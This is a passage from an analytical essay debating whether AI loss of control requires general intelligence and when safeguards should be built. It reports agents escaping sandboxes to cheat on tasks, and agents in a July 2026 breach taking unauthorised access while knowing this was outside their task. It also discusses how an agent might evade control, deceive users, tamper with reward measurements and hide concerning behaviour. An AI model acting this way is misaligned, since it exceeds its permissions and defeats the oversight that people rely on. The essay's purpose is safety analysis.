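The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic has described agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log these incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate what caused the worst ones and how training contributed. Calculating an incident rate from these logs would also require companies to publish how many agents they ran, for how long and with which safeguards.

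## Whether distance from general intelligence makes control a distant problem

Few people would call the agents behind the July breach generally intelligent, but the damage they did was also limited. A critic can reasonably reply that a serious loss of control would take a much more capable system, and that such a system is far off. The reply depends on four premises:

1. The present path will not reach general intelligence.
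2. No other path will reach it soon.
3. Serious loss of control requires general intelligence.
4. Preparation can wait until general intelligence is near.

The first three together imply that serious loss of control is far off. The advice that nobody needs to work on it yet also depends on the fourth.

Doubts about present methods support only the first premise, which could be true even if the conclusion is false. For example, language models might stop improving in 2028, and a company with a different design might reach general intelligence in 2031. Or nobody might reach it for a century, but agents that are excellent at hacking and poor at most other things might do great damage in the meantime.

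Small doubts about each premise also add up. Someone who is 80 percent sure of each one, given those before it, should be only 41 percent sure that all four are true. The conclusion could still be right for another reason, such as LeCun's view that good engineering prevents these problems.

### The case for waiting

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known argument for waiting in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. He said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Either might become a real problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how to do anything productive about it now. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". His evidence was that translation programs had processed nearly every text in both English and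 Chinese, and still translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that.

In *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains*, Ng added that almost all the value of deep learning came from supervised learning, which needs labelled data. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, but said nobody could predict when it would come. Within about five years, GPT-3 showed how much a network could learn from unlabelled text. GPT-3 was not human-level AI, but it shows how quickly a list of technical limits can go out of date. Ng's other point has held up better, because it is hard to do useful safety research on a machine that nobody can describe.

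Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who used to run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, describes seven mistakes that lead people to expect too much of AI too soon (Brooks, 2017). One is to judge a machine's general competence from its performance on one task. A person who recognises a game of frisbee in a photograph can also say whether a frisbee is edible, but the image-labelling programs of the time could not answer that question.

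Another mistake is to assume that exponential growth will continue. The storage in a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have reached 160,000 gigabytes by 2017. But once people could carry all their music, they had little use for more, and the best iPhone of 2017 had 256 gigabytes.

Brooks also argues that superintelligence will not take anyone by surprise. He expects grumpy and annoying machines first, then belligerent ones, and only much later any that want to get rid of people, with people adapting along the way. He adds that physical equipment changes slowly. He still saw factory computers running a version of Windows from 1990, and he expects people to be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come".

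Brooks's record supports him more on how technology spreads than on what software can do. In 2017 he wrote that no program understood a page of computer code as well as a student after a month of classes, which is no longer true. But *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) finds that the forecasts he gave dates for in 2018, mostly about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, were on the whole slightly too optimistic.

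In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an August 2026 essay, Brooks writes that a new research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software then typically needs 20 years or more to spread widely, and technologies that reshape the economy take over 50. Brooks first saw a talk about a self-driving car on a motorway in 1987. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American company, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. When a reader suggested that these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people had made the same mistake about every earlier technology.

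Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop a similar idea in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt those products as separate steps, and they expect adoption to take decades where mistakes have serious consequences. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around the motors.

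Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption also gives people time to keep control. Organisations will not normally let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. They expect ordinary engineering safeguards, such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shut-offs, to provide much of this control, and they expect more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They still recommend measures that make society more resilient and that would be useful even if their forecast turned out wrong.

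LeCun is confident because he expects future systems to be controllable by design, with people setting both the objective and the guardrails for their planning. He has also long denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. In the interview, he said he had "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, which he called "totally preventable". Forlini's headline connects that phrase with human extinction, which LeCun separately said did not worry him "at all".

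### Other routes to general intelligence

Many of the best-known critics of language models, including Sutton, Silver and LeCun, are trying to build an alternative. They may all fail, but anyone who trusts their view of what language models lack should also give some weight to their belief that they know how to supply it.

Brooks's time scales are the best reason to expect a long wait. By his count, language models took some 60 years of research after the type of artificial neuron they use became established in 1960. But research on the next approach may have started long ago. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023, and that someone had already written the key paper. He was right about both. The paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had appeared in June 2017, though he admits he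 had no idea it would be the key one. The key paper for the next approach may also already exist, unrecognised.

A new approach to AI could also advance quickly. Byrnes, who studies the brain and AI safety, expects language models to fall short of general intelligence, though he is not sure. He thinks general intelligence will depend mainly on a learning algorithm like the one in the human cortex. If somebody finds that algorithm, companies could quickly switch to it using the chips, software and trained engineers they already have for neural networks. He guesses that training such a system from scratch to the level of a competent adult would take months rather than years, since many copies could practise at once and combine what they learned.

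According to Byrnes, most of the research on such an algorithm would happen while it still worked badly and few people were paying attention. A system that could permanently escape control might then arrive a couple of years after the first obvious problems, or at the same time. Brooks, by contrast, expects a long series of ever more annoying machines. Neither can test his expectation because the algorithm does not exist, but Byrnes's account shows how gradual research can still surprise nearly everyone.

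Experts can misjudge the timing of a breakthrough in either direction. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, recounts how the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933. Within a day, Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One story proves little, and fusion power, which physicists have been predicting for some 70 years, is an example of the opposite error.

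Language models could also help researchers find a better method sooner, since they already write much of the code that AI researchers use. They only need to help people test ideas faster, which doesn't require general intelligence. If METR is roughly right that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, researchers whose main method eventually fails could still find the next one sooner than Brooks's historical averages suggest.

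### What an agent needs in order to escape control

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, has argued that an AI could be dangerous without matching people at everything. An agent that acts on its own could do great harm with a few strong skills, such as hacking and persuasion. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his warning that machines with their own "preservation goals" could put humanity at risk of extinction within ten years. He is warning about machines far more capable than today's, but the danger he describes comes from goals and the ability to act on them. A machine could have both and still be unable to do jobs such as nursing or plumbing.

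Software can escape its maker's control without any intelligence. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of machines, by a common estimate about a tenth of those connected to the internet. Administrators removed it within days because it could not respond to what they did. The intelligence a system needs to stay out of control therefore depends on how hard and how long people try to stop it.

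A lasting loss of control would require much more than the Morris program or the July agents had. The system would need to keep getting computing power and money, avoid detection, repair its own failures and adapt to countermeasures over months or years. Some of the components that critics consider missing would matter a great deal here. For example, an agent that forgets everything between sessions would be at a disadvantage against people who learn from each encounter. Notes and cooperation between copies could partly make up for this, as the July agents' shared messages did for a few days, but nobody knows how much.

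The premise that serious loss of control requires general intelligence is most plausible for a permanent takeover by AI, and much less plausible for a large cyberattack or the sabotage of essential services. The abilities that make up general intelligence may also arrive at different times. If those needed to escape control come before those needed for, say, physical work, a forecast of when AI will have all of them will give too late a date for the dangerous ones.

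Another reason Brooks dismisses the danger is that he thinks any machine smart enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing problems for people. This may well be true, but understanding a problem doesn't guarantee caring about it. Many of the July agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and carried on. Byrnes points to human sociopaths, who can be highly competent and understand other people well.

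Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that understanding and skill give a system no power unless people grant it. Byrnes disputes this with the example of Stalin, who gained power through strategy and by winning allies. Nobody decided to give Stalin control of a country, and he could not have beaten everyone else in Russia in a fight. Byrnes also doubts that companies would keep using AI only as an assistant. An owner who can start one business with an AI adviser could start thousands by letting AI systems run them, and closer supervision would only slow the owner down.

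The July breach is evidence for both sides. The agents took access that nobody had given them. This happened inside a research company, before the product had reached customers, so slow adoption by factories and hospitals offered no protection. But the failures were mostly of ordinary safeguards, such as network isolation and the response to alarms, which are the measures Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They could be right about how to control AI even if their slow timetable is too reassuring.

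### Whether the next design will be easier to control

LeCun and Byrnes both expect general intelligence to come from something other than language models, but they disagree about how hard it will be to control. LeCun thinks a planner with built-in guardrails will do only what people want, whereas Byrnes thinks the most likely replacement for language models will be harder to control than they are.

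Byrnes argues that a language model picks up much of its behaviour, including habits such as politeness and respect for rules, from human text before it receives any reward. He expects the next design to work more like a brain, learning and planning from experience, with reward determining its goals. He uses MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games by planning, to show that good motives don't appear by themselves. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and never develop a motive to help anyone. Somebody therefore has to design a reward that produces good motives, and he says nobody yet knows how.

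LeCun, among others, has argued that a machine would resist being switched off only if someone deliberately gave it a motive to do so. Byrnes replies that many harmless-sounding goals lead to the same motive. For example, an AI driven by curiosity might work out that people could stop giving it interesting things to do, and try to gain control of its own situation to prevent that.

He criticises Silver and Sutton's "Era of Experience" paper on the same basis. The paper proposes rewards drawn from real-world measurements and corrected by users' feedback, so it depends on that feedback staying reliable. But an agent that can plan might find that it gets more reward by deceiving or pressuring users, or by tampering with the measurements, than by serving users well. If signs of human concern would lead to a change in its reward, it also has a reason to hide whatever would cause concern.

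Turner's argument that trained systems don't necessarily seek reward gives little reassurance here, because it doesn't cover agents that plan to increase their future rewards, the kind Byrnes has in mind. But Byrnes is describing a design that nobody has built, so his account of its motives is a prediction. Reward has also begun to shape more of language models' behaviour, which may weaken the contrast he draws.

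LeCun's guardrails have a related problem, because a planner searches for whatever scores best. Suppose it considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the guardrails catch 99.9 percent of the harmful ones. Ten get through. If these ten score highest because they break limits that safe plans stay within, the planner will choose one of them. Engineers could add independent checks or limit the search, and these might be enough. But the design still depends on good guardrails, and LeCun has not shown how to write them for an open-ended world.

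Bengio is also looking for a safer design. His non-profit organisation, LawZero, is working on what he calls a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own and could act as a check on other systems. Goldman (2026) reports that Bengio's new research has made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". He shares some of LeCun's hope for a better design, but he thinks people have to build it in time, whereas LeCun thinks the technology is already heading there.

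### How long preparation takes

Russell objects to Ng's comparison because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending enormous sums on making AI more capable. He thinks a closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they got there. He also asks whether anyone would put off preparing for an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 50 years. The right time to start depends on how long preparations take as well as when the danger arrives.

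Suppose that adequate safeguards take eight years to develop, and that there is a 20 percent chance of needing them within eight years. Anyone who does nothing for eight years accepts a 20 percent chance that the need will arise before the work has even begun. Finishing in time is harder still. If the risk is the same every year, about 2.75 percent, these are the chances that the need comes before the safeguards are ready:

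| Work begins | Safeguards ready | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| Now | In 8 years | 20% |
| In 4 years | In 12 years | 28% |
| In 8 years | In 16 years | 36% |

Even if work starts immediately, there is a 20 percent chance that the safeguards will be late, though half-finished safeguards may be better than none. Waiting eight years raises that chance to 36 percent. The 20 percent is an assumption, but not an extreme one. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied a roughly 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050, which would give about 16 percent in the next eight years if spread evenly over the period.

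Ng's advice makes sense if his own dates are right. If the yearly risk were 0.1 percent, waiting eight years would raise the chance of being late only from 0.8 to 1.6 percent, and other problems might deserve the money more. His conclusion therefore depends on being confident that general intelligence is centuries away, but he said "I don't know" when he made that forecast.

Waiting would also be safe if a reliable warning came at least eight years ahead. In Brooks's argument, grumpy machines would be that warning. Byrnes doubts this for two reasons. First, a capable system with bad aims would have a strong incentive to behave well until it could win, much as people planning a coup usually don't start with a feeble attempt. Second, people often respond poorly even to obvious warnings. He notes that years after COVID-19, governments had done far too little to prevent the next pandemic.

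The events of 2026 partly support Brooks, since misbehaving agents have appeared while people could still shut them down. They also partly support Byrnes, because OpenAI missed or dismissed several signs of trouble in the weeks before the breach. LeCun's own explanation is another reason to start early. If the incidents were preventable and, as he told Forlini, many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity, then the work to prevent more of them is already overdue.

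### The costs of starting early

Early safety work may be wasted if it prepares for the wrong kind of system. Much of the theoretical research on AI safety before 2020 assumed an agent that maximises an explicit utility function, and it gave little practical guidance for training language models. Safeguards developed for language models over the next eight years could likewise prove of little use if Sutton, LeCun or Byrnes is right about what comes next.

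In the example above, starting immediately lowers the chance of being late by 16 percentage points compared with waiting eight years. If there is a 75 percent chance that the work will not fit the system that eventually arrives, the average benefit falls to 4 points. That could still justify a modest research budget if the harm would be very great, but it would not justify every expensive measure.

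Some early work does carry over. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, showed that they could use people's preferences to train simulated robots and game-playing agents. The method became RLHF, which developers later used on language models that did not exist when the research began. It also helped turn those models into popular products, which probably encouraged the race to build more capable ones. Critics can count that against early safety work.

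Regulation has other drawbacks. Ng thought fear of evil machines was already leading governments to neglect the jobs that AI would displace. According to De Agostini's *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (2026), LeCun worries less about extinction than about regulatory capture, in which dominant companies could shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and create single points of failure. LeCun's company and his support for openly shared models give him an interest in lighter rules, but the concern is reasonable because large companies can more easily afford licences and audits.

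People's views on regulating AI don't follow from how near they think general intelligence is. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, forecast that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027. He has nevertheless argued for strong regulation for years, because companies are giving unreliable systems to millions of people. In 2023 he told a US Senate committee that AI needed an international agency and safety reviews before wide release, like those for medicines. A system that lacks common sense may misunderstand its instructions, so a missing component can make control harder. Byrnes, who fears that AI will one day wipe out or disempower humanity, has been unenthusiastic about regulating large training runs. He would rather have researchers solve the problem of motives before they discover the learning algorithm.

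Safeguards that don't depend on how a system learns are less likely to be designed for the wrong system. Any agent that works through computers needs isolated test environments, limited permissions, records of what it did and staff who can stop it. Brooks predicts that by 2036 language models will be surrounded by mechanisms "to keep them boxed in". He adds that nobody has yet invented these mechanisms for most applications, so there is control work to do now even on his slow timetable.
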